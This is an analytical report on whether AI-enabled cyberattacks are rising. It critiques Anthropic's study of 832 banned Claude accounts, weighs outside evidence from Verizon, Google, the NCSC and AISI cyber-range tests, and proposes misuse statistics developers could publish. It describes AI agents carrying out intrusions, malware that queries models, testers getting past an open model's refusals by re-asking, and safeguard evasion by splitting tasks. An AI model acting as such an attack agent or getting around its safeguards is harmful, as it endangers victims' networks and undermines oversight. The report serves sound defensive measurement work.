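The researchers summarized each account's activity, picked out the hacking methods in the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalog of hacking techniques. According to MITRE's *Get Started*, a tactic is the reason for an attacker's action, and a technique is how the attacker does it. For example, getting into a network is a tactic, and phishing is one technique for it. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques, such as phishing with an infected attachment.

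This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. A shared catalog lets analysts compare a Russian spy with a teenage malware writer, but MITRE warns that the catalog contains only behavior that someone has already observed. Guru and colleagues found no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next, which they consider the most dangerous current use of AI by attackers.

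An observation also doesn't mean that an attack worked. Anthropic gave most of the data to the telecommunications company Verizon before publishing the study. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) explains that the data include both code that people wrote with Claude and actions that Claude carried out as an agent. The code is level two on the success ladder, and the actions may be level three. The study does not separate the two or report how many requests Claude refused.

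Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, including 560 that used it to write malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. About 80 percent misused Claude Code, but many of them may have used it to write and test software, much as ordinary programmers do. The 80 percent may also be too high for hackers in general, because the researchers needed detailed records, and an agent leaves a detailed record of commands and results.

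### How the risk score works

The researchers call their measure the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. An account gets points in three areas, and the total runs from 0 to 100.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to give the harmful help requested, and a way of using it that allows automation |
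| Impact | 0–30 | High scores from Anthropic's classifiers, and serious actual or potential consequences in the investigators' judgment |

"Vulnerability" here refers to Claude, not the victim's network. An account gets the most vulnerability points for using Claude Code or the API, which lets other software send requests to the model. For the threat part, Claude itself grades the attacker's technical skill from the prompts and the tools used.

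Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack without a weakness to exploit will fail. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead, because they want to find cases that deserve defenders' attention even when one part is missing or unclear.

Suppose a man uses Claude to write working malware, and investigators find no sign that he has released it. He gets 28 points for threat, 26 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying the three scores would give zero, and the case would be overlooked. Adding them gives 54, which is above the study's average of 46.8. The researchers give a similar example of a beginner who means no harm but accidentally creates a dangerous program while experimenting with a coding agent. The company would still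 want to know what its model had produced.

The disadvantage of adding is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is. The man with the unreleased malware is at level two on the success ladder, yet he could outscore a thief at level four who got only a little help from Claude. The rise from 33.5 to 56.1 percent therefore doesn't mean that more attackers harmed someone.

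The score also doesn't measure uplift. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill, connections and caution, which a person can have without any help from Claude. An expert spy who uses Claude only to save typing could get a high threat score while gaining little. The researchers still sometimes treat the score as a measure of uplift, as when they write that the attackers who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily more technically skilled than others.

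### What changed, and what didn't

The researchers sort the scores into low, medium, high and critical risk. Verizon reports that fewer than 1 percent of the 793 accounts in the data through February 2026, or seven at most, were at high or critical risk. The rise in "medium risk or higher" is therefore nearly all due to a larger share of medium-risk accounts and a smaller share of low-risk ones.

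People's requests to Claude changed much less than the scores did. The median account used it for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed largely the same. The researchers call the change "a subtle directional shift". Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose 8.9 percent, and automated data theft rose 6.2 percent. Building malware and other tools fell 12 percent, and phishing fell 8.6 percent.

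It isn't clear whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If 100 accounts used Claude for account discovery in the first half, a relative increase of 8.9 percent would bring the number to 109, which could explain little of the rise in the scores. If each half had 416 accounts, an increase of 8.9 percentage points would mean about 37 more accounts, a more substantial change.

Guru and colleagues write that the growth in risk is concentrated among people who used Claude for the most harmful activities, including lateral movement and stealing stored passwords. Readers can't check this from the published numbers. If the two halves had equal numbers of accounts, about 94 more accounts were at medium risk or higher in the second half than in the first. Even if all 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement came from the second half, they would make up little more than half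 of that increase.

The researchers also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they don't publish the number of accounts in each half.

### Is the rise just chance?

A sample of 832 accounts is large enough to answer this with some confidence. Since the study doesn't give the size of the two halves, assume that each had 416 accounts. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is then

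√(0.335 × 0.665 / 416 + 0.561 × 0.439 / 416) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. Doubling it gives the usual margin for chance, about 7 points. The actual rise was 22.6 points, more than three times the margin.

The conclusion would hold even if the two halves had unequal numbers of accounts. With 200 accounts in the first half and 632 in the second, the margin of error would be about 8 points.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats every account as a separate attacker, and the researchers use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. Hackers often have several accounts, as GTG-1002 did. If every attacker in the study had four accounts with the same score, the study would cover only 208 attackers, and the margin would double to about 13 points. The rise would still be much larger than the margin, so something other than luck changed between the two halves.

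### The same rise with the same attackers

The calculation rules out chance only if Anthropic sampled both halves the same way. If riskier accounts became easier to find, they would make up more of the sample even if attackers had not changed.

In the first half, 33.5 percent of the accounts were at medium risk or higher and 66.5 percent were at low risk, which gives odds of 0.50. In the second half, the shares were 56.1 and 43.9 percent, which gives odds of 1.28, about 2.5 times as high. The whole rise would therefore also appear if attackers stayed the same but riskier accounts became about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones.

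The table below shows how this could happen, with an invented population of 4,160 attackers that is identical in both halves.

| | All attackers, each half | In the sample, first half | In the sample, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk or higher | 1,390 | 139 (10%) | 233 (16.8%) |
| Low risk | 2,770 | 277 (10%) | 183 (6.6%) |
| Share at medium risk or higher | 33% | 33% | 56% |

A factor of 2.5 could build up over the several steps an account must pass to enter the sample. Anthropic must detect the account, investigate it, and learn enough to describe its techniques. If riskier accounts were 36 percent more likely than the others to pass each of these three steps, they would be about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample (1.36 × 1.36 × 1.36 ≈ 2.5).

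### Did detection change during the year?

Anthropic's detection almost certainly improved during the study. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the rise, but they don't estimate by how much. In November 2025, during the second half of the study, Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign and said that it had expanded its detection and developed better classifiers. The automatic detection that Anthropic added after the Vietnam intrusions, which it disclosed in August, probably had most of its effect in the second half too.

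Both improvements were aimed at people breaking into networks, the activity most closely associated with high scores, so they would probably have increased the share of risky accounts in the sample. But better detection can also lower the average risk. A new classifier might catch hundreds of beginners writing crude malware. It might also catch intruders before Anthropic sees them spread through a network, so their accounts would get lower scores than they would have a few months earlier.

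Better classifiers can affect the results in a second way, because Anthropic uses classifiers both to find accounts and to score them. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind Anthropic's risk ratings. Suppose an attacker sends Claude 50 requests, and the old classifiers flag four of them. A year later, another attacker sends the same 50 requests, and the new classifiers flag nine, so the second attacker looks riskier. This problem is separate from selection, because it would happen even if Anthropic caught every hacker on its platform. The study doesn't say whether Anthropic used the same versions of its classifiers to score all the accounts.

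A small shift in scores could raise the share of accounts at medium risk or higher from 33.5 to 56.1 percent. If the two halves contain equal numbers of accounts, about 45 percent of all the accounts were at medium risk or higher, so the line between low and medium probably lies near the average score, where many accounts are. If the scores also follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within 10 points of the average, a six-point rise in every account's score would be enough.

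The researchers tested whether technical skill distorts the results by removing it from the score. The accounts stayed in nearly the same order, with the top six unchanged. This test is useful because grading skill takes judgment, and Claude did the grading. But Anthropic had no obvious reason to grade skill differently in the second half. The classifier scores are more likely to have changed, and the researchers report no such test without them.

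### New models and new products

Claude also changed, as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November. Hackers moved from chatting with Claude to using Claude Code. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's attack relied on model features that were absent or much less developed a year earlier.

These changes can raise the score even if people ask for the same things. A more capable model can add points for vulnerability, and so can a move from the chat window to Claude Code. If attackers got better help from a newer model, the higher score is justified and would be the kind of evidence needed to show that growing capability benefits attackers. But the researchers publish only total scores for the two halves, with no breakdown by model version, so readers can't tell whether the rise came from the models, the attackers or the classifiers.

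The move to Claude Code is probably not the main explanation. Guru and colleagues found that people who used only chat, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. If Claude Code added many points, its users should look riskier than chat users, unless the chat users offset the difference by doing more dangerous things.

### The move into networks

The best evidence for a real change among attackers is the shift from phishing and malware toward account discovery and data theft. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes this as a move from getting into a system to working inside it. The shift doesn't depend directly on the risk score, since the researchers counted techniques separately. It also fits the case reports, in which agents worked inside victims' networks much more often in 2026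 than in early 2025.

But a change in the sample could also produce this shift. Suppose that in both halves, 40 percent of the riskier accounts and 20 percent of the low-risk ones used Claude for account discovery. When the riskier accounts grow from 33.5 to 56.1 percent of the sample, the overall share rises from about 27 to 31 percent. That is a relative increase of 17 percent, almost twice the 8.9 percent in the study, even though neither group's behavior has changed. The shift in techniques and the rise in scores are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

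The shift was also small. Guru and colleagues note that people used Claude more in the early stages of an attack than in later ones, and that this pattern was stable all year. Lateral movement, data theft and two other late-stage tactics together made up only 8.7 percent of all observations.

Anthropic goes further and concludes that AI can now do this work inside networks for less skilled attackers. One of its reasons is that the least skilled people in the study used Claude for about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20, a fairly small difference. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was also weak, at 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation.

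These figures suggest that an attacker's skill is a poor guide to how worrying their use of Claude is. They don't show that unskilled people succeeded at things they couldn't do before. A beginner who asks for help with 16 techniques may fail at all of them, and an expert may ask about only a few because the rest are easy. The researchers also report seeing more low- and mid-skill attackers using Claude in live operations in the second half. This would be better evidence, but they don't say how many more.

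### How much of the rise is real?

Some readers have taken the rise at face value. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an analysis by a London law firm, advises companies to stop assuming that unskilled attackers pose little danger. That advice may be sensible, since being too careful usually costs a company less than a break-in, but it requires much less evidence than a claim about how fast attackers are improving.

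Mishcon de Reya also concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, since those attackers may avoid Claude. This is a good reason to think the level of risk is higher than the study suggests, but it affects the trend only if the share of attackers who avoid Claude changed. If more of the capable attackers left during the second half, perhaps because of publicity about the bans, the risk among all attackers may have risen even more than the study indicates.

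Changes in detection and scoring probably explain part of the rise, but not all of it. Anthropic's detection changed a lot, but the case reports also describe attackers doing more with agents over the same period. Suppose riskier accounts became 1.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to the others, instead of the 2.5 times needed to explain the whole rise. That change alone would have raised the share at medium risk or higher from 33.5 to about 43 percent. The remaining 13 points would have to come from more dangerous attackers, more capable models or more sensitive classifiers.

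## Does evidence from outside the developers agree?

Anthropic itself found, banned and scored the 832 accounts, so its study can't show how much of the rise came from better detection. Security companies, government agencies and incident investigators see attacks from the victims' side. Their evidence is most useful if it didn't come from an AI developer, shows that the attacker used AI, and covers enough time to reveal a change. Very little of it meets all three conditions.

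### Cases that outsiders confirmed

The best outside evidence concerns GTG-20006, the Russian group that broke into companies running hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft (2026) described the hotel campaign on July 31, about six weeks before Anthropic did, and attributed it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. The two accounts match even in small details. Both describe malware that stops a victim's computer from receiving security updates. Microsoft found a program posing as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic lists the name CloudSyncSvc among the group's malware.

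Others had noticed the campaign even earlier. The security company ReliaQuest reported part of it on July 23. Four days later, *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, described hijacked Wi-Fi equipment in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. So there is good evidence for the break-ins besides Anthropic's own account.

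Outsiders have confirmed the attacks, but not how much Claude contributed to them. Microsoft wrote that the hackers used AI to support "a significant portion" of these operations, though it may have learned some of this from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it thanked for helping with the investigation. Its own analysis of the malware is weaker evidence. One program had such consistent and descriptive comments that Microsoft thought the author might have used AI, but careful programmers write comments like that too.

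Outsiders themselves found the use of AI in two other pieces of malware. Ukraine's CERT-UA reported the program that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, and ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, Android malware that gets instructions from Gemini. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the first public reports on PROMPTSPY focused on how it used Gemini to stay active on a phone. Google's later analysis found that the malware's developers had designed it for a wider range of tasks.

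Both programs contact a model while they run, so an analyst with a copy can see that they use AI. Malware written with Claude may contain no trace of a model. The kind of misuse that outsiders can most easily confirm is therefore fairly unusual, and two programs are too few to show whether it is becoming more common.

### A flaw that nobody had reported

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first attack code that it believed someone had developed with AI for a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. Prominent criminals were planning together to use it against many systems at once. The attack worked on a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. It let someone with a valid password skip the second login check, which is often a code sent to the user's phone.

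Google had no chat logs to prove that the criminals had used AI, so it relied on the code. The first clues were the code's textbook-style explanations and invented severity score.

The type of flaw was another clue. The tool's developers had written an exception that contradicted their own login rules. Automated scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe data handling, but this program ran as written. A language model can read the code, infer the rules' purpose, and detect that the exception defeats it.

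Google has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the attack code, but the evidence is stronger for the writing. If a criminal had found the flaw by reading the software's code and then asked a model to write the attack code, the result would look much the same. People also found flaws of this type long before language models existed.

Google did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini, and it did not name another model. A search of Gemini's records alone would therefore have found nothing. The developer of the model they did use may have seen only a request to review an open-source program's login code, which is ordinary work for a programmer.

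The case is at level two on the success ladder, although the flaw was serious, because Google's warning may have stopped the attack before it began.

### How many breaches involve AI?

The AI findings in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches can't independently confirm the 832-account study, because the two use mostly the same data. The report as a whole draws on one of the largest collections of evidence about break-ins. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, with data from almost a hundred contributors, including incident investigators, law enforcement and insurance brokers. But Verizon wondered whether a victim would notice that an attacker had used AI, so it turned to Anthropic to study the question, in what Guru and colleagues describe as a partnership.

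Verizon's breach figures are independent of Anthropic and can serve as a partial check. Phishing made up 44 percent of the network-entry methods that the banned users sought Claude's help with. Verizon had earlier found that the use of AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled. Yet phishing was the starting point of 16 percent of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing against organizations more successful.

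That is plausible, but the number of victims can grow even if phishing's share of breaches stays steady. If phishing started 160 of 1,000 breaches one year and 320 of 2,000 the next, its share would remain at 16 percent while the number of victims doubled. Verizon also notes that its data leave out fraud against individuals, where better-written messages may matter more.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20 to 31 percent, overtaking stolen passwords. It presents this figure alongside the claim that AI is "accelerating attacks from months to hours", but the data don't show that AI caused the rise or that it was involved in 31 percent of breaches.

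Verizon's report points to other possible causes. The typical organization had to fix 16 flaws that attackers were known to exploit, up from 11 the year before. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of such flaws, down from 38 percent, which gave attackers more openings whether or not they used AI. Verizon also began collecting more data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. This may have raised the figure, since criminals can use a single flaw against hundreds of companies.

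The breaches in the report took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so they can't confirm or refute what Anthropic and Google reported about agents in 2026. That period includes the months when GTG-2002 was demanding ransoms, but the median ransom paid fell slightly, from $150,000 to $139,875.

Verizon also analyzed Anthropic's data to find out whether attackers wanted help with unusual methods. For each technique, it counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. The banned users therefore mostly asked for help with familiar methods, which fits OpenAI's finding of no new abilities. But the analysis relied on MITRE's catalog, which lists only known techniques, so it might have missed new ones.

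The most direct figure on AI in real breaches comes from the technology company IBM. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, IBM's 2026 study found that more than one in four organizations had experienced an attack that used AI, up 56 percent from the previous year, which implies a rise from about 16 to 25 percent. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* gives the sample as 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, so the figure applies only to breached organizations, not to all companies.

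If the previous year's sample was about as large, the rise of nine percentage points is probably not due to chance, since the usual margin of error would be about five points. It is less clear how the victims knew that attackers had used AI. A company can recognize a cloned voice on the phone more easily than a script that a model repaired. Companies may also have become quicker to suspect AI after the publicity about GTG-1002 in November 2025. IBM's figure suggests that attackers used AI more often, but it could be well above or below the true share.

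Criminal forums are another possible source, because they show what attackers offer one another. But an advertisement is weak evidence of an attack. GTG-5004 advertised ransomware, for example, and Anthropic reported no buyers.

### A rise in Britain

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organizations that hackers have attacked. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. The NCSC can therefore see attacks involving any company's model, or a model that no company controls. It is only partly independent of the AI developers, since they may be among its industry sources.

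For most of 2026, British officials warned of a rise in cyberattacks that had not yet appeared. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, said AI would transform hacking within months. By September, software makers were releasing fixes at a record rate, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an "unprecedented rise" in attacks in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws.

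The message had changed three weeks later, when the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organizations in several sectors reporting incidents (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were using publicly available frameworks for hacking with agents. One of these was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

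Both November statements may be true. If hackers who already attacked British companies began using agents, AI-assisted attacks would rise without any increase in the total. The NCSC may also have taken until late November to recognize a pattern that began in September.

This is the best outside evidence of a change over time, but it includes no numbers. The rise may also look larger than it was because these frameworks are "noisy", meaning they leave obvious traces, so an investigator can recognize them more easily than the work of a hacker who pasted commands from a chatbot in 2025.

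The NCSC attributed the rise mainly to the spread of these frameworks, combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. If the NCSC is right, much of the recent growth may be missing from the misuse reports, because developers can see little of how people use open models or resold access.

The agency also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It said the agents' tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, but it still described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability" because they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. OpenAI and Anthropic could each cite these findings to support their own definition of uplift. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally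 changing their goals.

### What the test networks measure

The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Some of its tests are short exercises in a single skill, while others use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

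The test was easier than many real attacks because the model started with access to the network, no one was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed on a second range, which simulates industrial control systems. The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both ranges.

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, found that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also notes that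 a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

These tests clearly show a change over time, which the breach statistics mostly can't. The institute also measures the longest hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, in hours of expert work. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of eight months (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

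### Do attacks follow the tests?

The dates don't show a simple sequence in which a model passes a test and criminals use the same ability some months later.

| Date | Tests | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | | GTG-1002 uses Claude for most of a spying campaign |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones | |
| May 2026 | | Google reports the zero-day it believes criminals developed with AI |
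| September 2026 | | The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC later reports begins |
| November 2026 | | Google reports exploit_agent, which attacks without a hacker directing each step |
| December 2026 | The institute reports that two models have solved Zero Energy | |

GTG-1002 attacked seven months before any model finished the test The Last Ones, and Google reported exploit_agent seven months after. Whether attackers were ahead of the test or behind it therefore depends on the case chosen. The dates are not quite comparable, because a developer may report an attack months after it happened.

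Attackers can succeed with a model that fails the test because they need less from it. To pass, a model has to take over the entire range without help, but GTG-1002's operators approved important steps and checked Claude's results. They could also fail against most of their targets and still succeed overall. A thief who only wants a customer database may find it halfway through the network and have no reason to continue.

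The rise that the NCSC dates from September came five months after Mythos Preview's success in April. This looks like the delay we would expect if attackers had to wait for open models to catch up. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Four to seven months after April is August to November, which includes September.

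The best open model the institute tested, GLM-5.2, had not caught up with Mythos Preview. It performed like Opus 4.6 on short tasks and like the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Neither Opus model had finished The Last Ones in the April comparison. The institute warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large advances of April. Some attackers may have used stronger models through resellers, and newer open models may have become available by autumn. Even so, the rise in Britain is weak evidence that criminals had gained access to abilities like those of Mythos Preview.

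Price may have mattered more. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. The institute estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. At such prices, an attacker can try many networks and accept a low success rate. Many cheap attempts fit the NCSC's explanation better than a sudden gain in ability does.

### Tests with the safeguards off

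The institute tested both Astra models with their hacking safeguards disabled, and it states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with them on. Disabling safeguards is a sensible way to measure capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. But the tests therefore can't show whether a criminal with an ordinary account would get the same help.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's model for approved security specialists, responded to 95 percent of requests for advanced hacking work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 percent. A version of Sol without its outer layer of hacking safeguards still responded to only 2 percent, so the model's own refusals were apparently enough to block most of the requests.

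These percentages don't show how well the safeguards would work against someone who splits a task into harmless-looking pieces. Also, a response doesn't always contain something useful.

Capability and safeguards can also improve in the same release. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions. Zero Energy measured only the gain in capability. If safeguards improve enough, a far more capable model can be less dangerous in public use. Suppose an older model could break into 30 of 100 networks without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent half of those break-ins, leaving 15. If a newer model could break into all 100 but its safeguards prevent 95 percent of the break-ins, it would get into five.

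For open-weight models, a test without safeguards is much closer to an attacker's actual conditions, because anyone with the weights can often remove the trained refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the institute's tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

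## What would have to be published to measure a trend?

The AI Security Institute can measure progress because it knows how many times it ran each model and how many runs succeeded. Developers could publish comparable figures on misuse without describing individual cases. The smallest useful version would be a quarterly table with the same columns each time. For each model and harm area, it would list the number of active users, the number of accounts the developer flagged, investigated and banned, and the highest level those accounts reached on the success ladder. It would also give the date of every change in detection.

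The table below describes an invented company with an older and a newer model. The company picks the accounts it investigates at random from the ones it flagged. To save space, the table counts only the investigated accounts that reached level four, which means harm to a victim. A real company's table should count the investigated accounts at every level.

| Harm area and model | Quarter | Active users | Flagged | Investigated | Banned | Reached level four | Detection changes |
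|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, older model | Jan–Mar | 40 million | 4,000 | 200 | 3,600 | 20 | None |
| | Apr–Jun | 30 million | 3,000 | 200 | 2,700 | 20 | None |
| Scams, newer model | Jan–Mar | 10 million | 1,000 | 200 | 900 | 20 | None |
| | Apr–Jun | 20 million | 3,000 | 200 | 2,700 | 20 | None |
| Hacking, older model | Jan–Mar | 40 million | 800 | 100 | 600 | 10 | None |
| | Apr–Jun | 30 million | 600 | 100 | 450 | 10 | None |
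| Hacking, newer model | Jan–Mar | 10 million | 200 | 100 | 150 | 20 | None |
| | Apr–Jun | 20 million | 1,200 | 100 | 900 | 5 | New classifier on May 1 |

On the newer model, the number of accounts flagged for scams tripled while the number of users doubled, so the rate rose by half, from 100 to 150 per million users. Detection didn't change, and the company banned 90 percent of the flagged accounts in both quarters, so false alarms probably don't explain the rise. Some scammers may have switched from the older model, where the company flagged 1,000 fewer accounts. But the total flagged on both models rose from 5,000 to 6,000, while the total number of users stayed at 50 million.

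We can therefore conclude from the table that scam attempts of the kind this company can detect became about 20 percent more common, but not that more people lost money. On the newer model, 20 of the 200 investigated accounts reached level four in each quarter, which is 10 percent with a margin of error of about four points. That puts the number of harmful accounts per million users between 6 and 14 in the first quarter and between 9 and 21 in the second. Since the ranges overlap, the rate of harm may not have changed.

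The hacking figures for the newer model changed more, but they don't support any conclusion about hackers. The rate of flagged accounts tripled, from 20 to 60 per million users, but the new classifier came into use midway through the second quarter. The share of investigated accounts that reached level four fell from 20 to 5 percent. The classifier may have stopped hackers before they did harm, or it may have flagged many beginners who would never have reached that level.

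The company could resolve part of this by keeping the old classifier running in the background and publishing how many accounts it would have flagged. If that number were 400 in the second quarter, or 20 per million users, the switch to the new classifier would probably explain the whole rise.

Publishing just the dates of safeguard changes would help. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic has updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk actors, but they don't say when. With a date, readers could check whether the rise in risk among the 832 banned accounts began before or after the update.

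### Four ways to learn more

A table like this one counts only the people a developer detects, and it can't show whether a better model or a new safeguard caused a change. Researchers could use four other designs to fill these gaps.

A developer could test whether better models help attackers by following the same people from one model version to the next. Their skills and goals stay roughly the same, so an improvement in their results is more likely to come from the model. The developer would need only stored conversations. The Chinese hackers who used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months probably used more than one version, and Anthropic could check whether they got further after an upgrade. The main weakness is that a developer can follow only people it was slow to catch or who returned after a ban, and they may not be typical. Hackers also improve with practice, so a fair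 comparison would need similar hackers who stayed on the old version during the same months.

A developer could measure a safeguard's effect by introducing it on one model but not on another. Anthropic has already created roughly these conditions by putting real-time safeguards against hacking on its most capable models, and its biology classifiers also block more on stronger models than on weaker ones. Suppose successful hacking falls from 40 cases to 10 on the model with the safeguard and from 40 to 30 on the model without it. Something that affected both models, such as a wave of arrests, probably explains a drop of 10 on each, and the safeguard explains the further drop of 20 on the first model.

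The main weakness of this design is displacement, where blocked hackers move to the unguarded model. If cases there rose from 40 to 60, the same calculation would give 50 prevented cases, even though the guarded model had only 40 to begin with. The total for both models would have fallen by just 10, from 80 to 70. Using the total avoids this error but still leaves out hackers who moved to a competitor.

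The most important missing number is the share of attackers that a developer catches. A developer can estimate this by having testers imitate scammers or hackers against practice targets, without warning the detection team. If the team catches 30 of 200 test accounts in a quarter, its detection rate is about 15 percent, and probably between 10 and 20 percent. If it also caught 600 real hackers that quarter, there were probably between 3,000 and 6,000 in total.

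The design's main weakness is that the estimate depends on how well testers imitate real misuse. Testers tend to copy misuse they already know about, and real attackers may be better at hiding. If the team really catches only 5 percent of hackers, there were 12,000. Repeating the same tests after every change in detection would still show how much the change mattered for familiar kinds of misuse. Test accounts would therefore be the best addition to the quarterly table, and a developer can use them without anyone else's cooperation.

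### Counting the attackers that nobody saw

Two developers can estimate how many attackers neither of them caught by using a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake probably holds many more fish than they have seen. For attackers, the formula is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

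where n₁ is the number of attackers that one developer caught, n₂ is the number that the other caught, m is the number that both caught, and N is the total. The formula assumes that being known to one developer doesn't affect an attacker's chance of being known to the other. In that case, the second developer should catch the same share of the first developer's attackers as of all attackers, so m/n₁ ≈ n₂/N. Solving for N gives the formula.

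Suppose the first developer catches 200 attackers, the second catches 150, and 30 attackers are in both groups. The estimated total is 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000. Together, the developers caught 320 different attackers, so about 680 escaped both.

The main weakness is that some attackers are easier for every developer to catch. When both developers catch the same careless people, m is too large and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers. Each developer has a 50 percent chance of catching each of the 200 careless ones and a 5 percent chance of catching each of the 800 careful ones. Each developer catches 140 attackers, and about 52 of these are caught by both, nearly all of them careless. The formula gives 140 × 140 / 52 ≈ 377, little more than a third of the true number.

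Tips between developers also lower the estimate, because they increase the number of attackers that both caught. A study should therefore leave out attackers whom one developer found through a tip from the other.

Other errors push the estimate up. If attackers use different names with each company and the developers recognize only 26 of the 52 matches, the estimate doubles to about 754. People who use only one company's model also inflate the estimate, because the other company could not have caught them. The estimate is most useful for comparing quarters, provided these errors stay about the same size.

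### What is already in place

By December 2026, developers were sharing information about attackers, and outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, had begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. California and the European Union also require developers to report certain incidents. None of this produces the figures in the quarterly table.

| Arrangement | Does it cover ordinary misuse? | Do the results become public? |
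|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing among developers | Yes | Only the cases that developers choose to publish |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Not in its first assessment | Yes, with redactions |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Not in the first phase | Yes, with redactions |
| Incident reports in California | No, mainly catastrophic harm | A yearly summary from 2027 |
| Incident reports in the EU | Only if the harm is serious | The law doesn't require it |

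Information-sharing between developers comes closest to covering ordinary misuse. Developers could use this information to check whether they have seen the same attackers, but they share it to stop particular people rather than to count attackers.

METR's access is much deeper. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions in categories it set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

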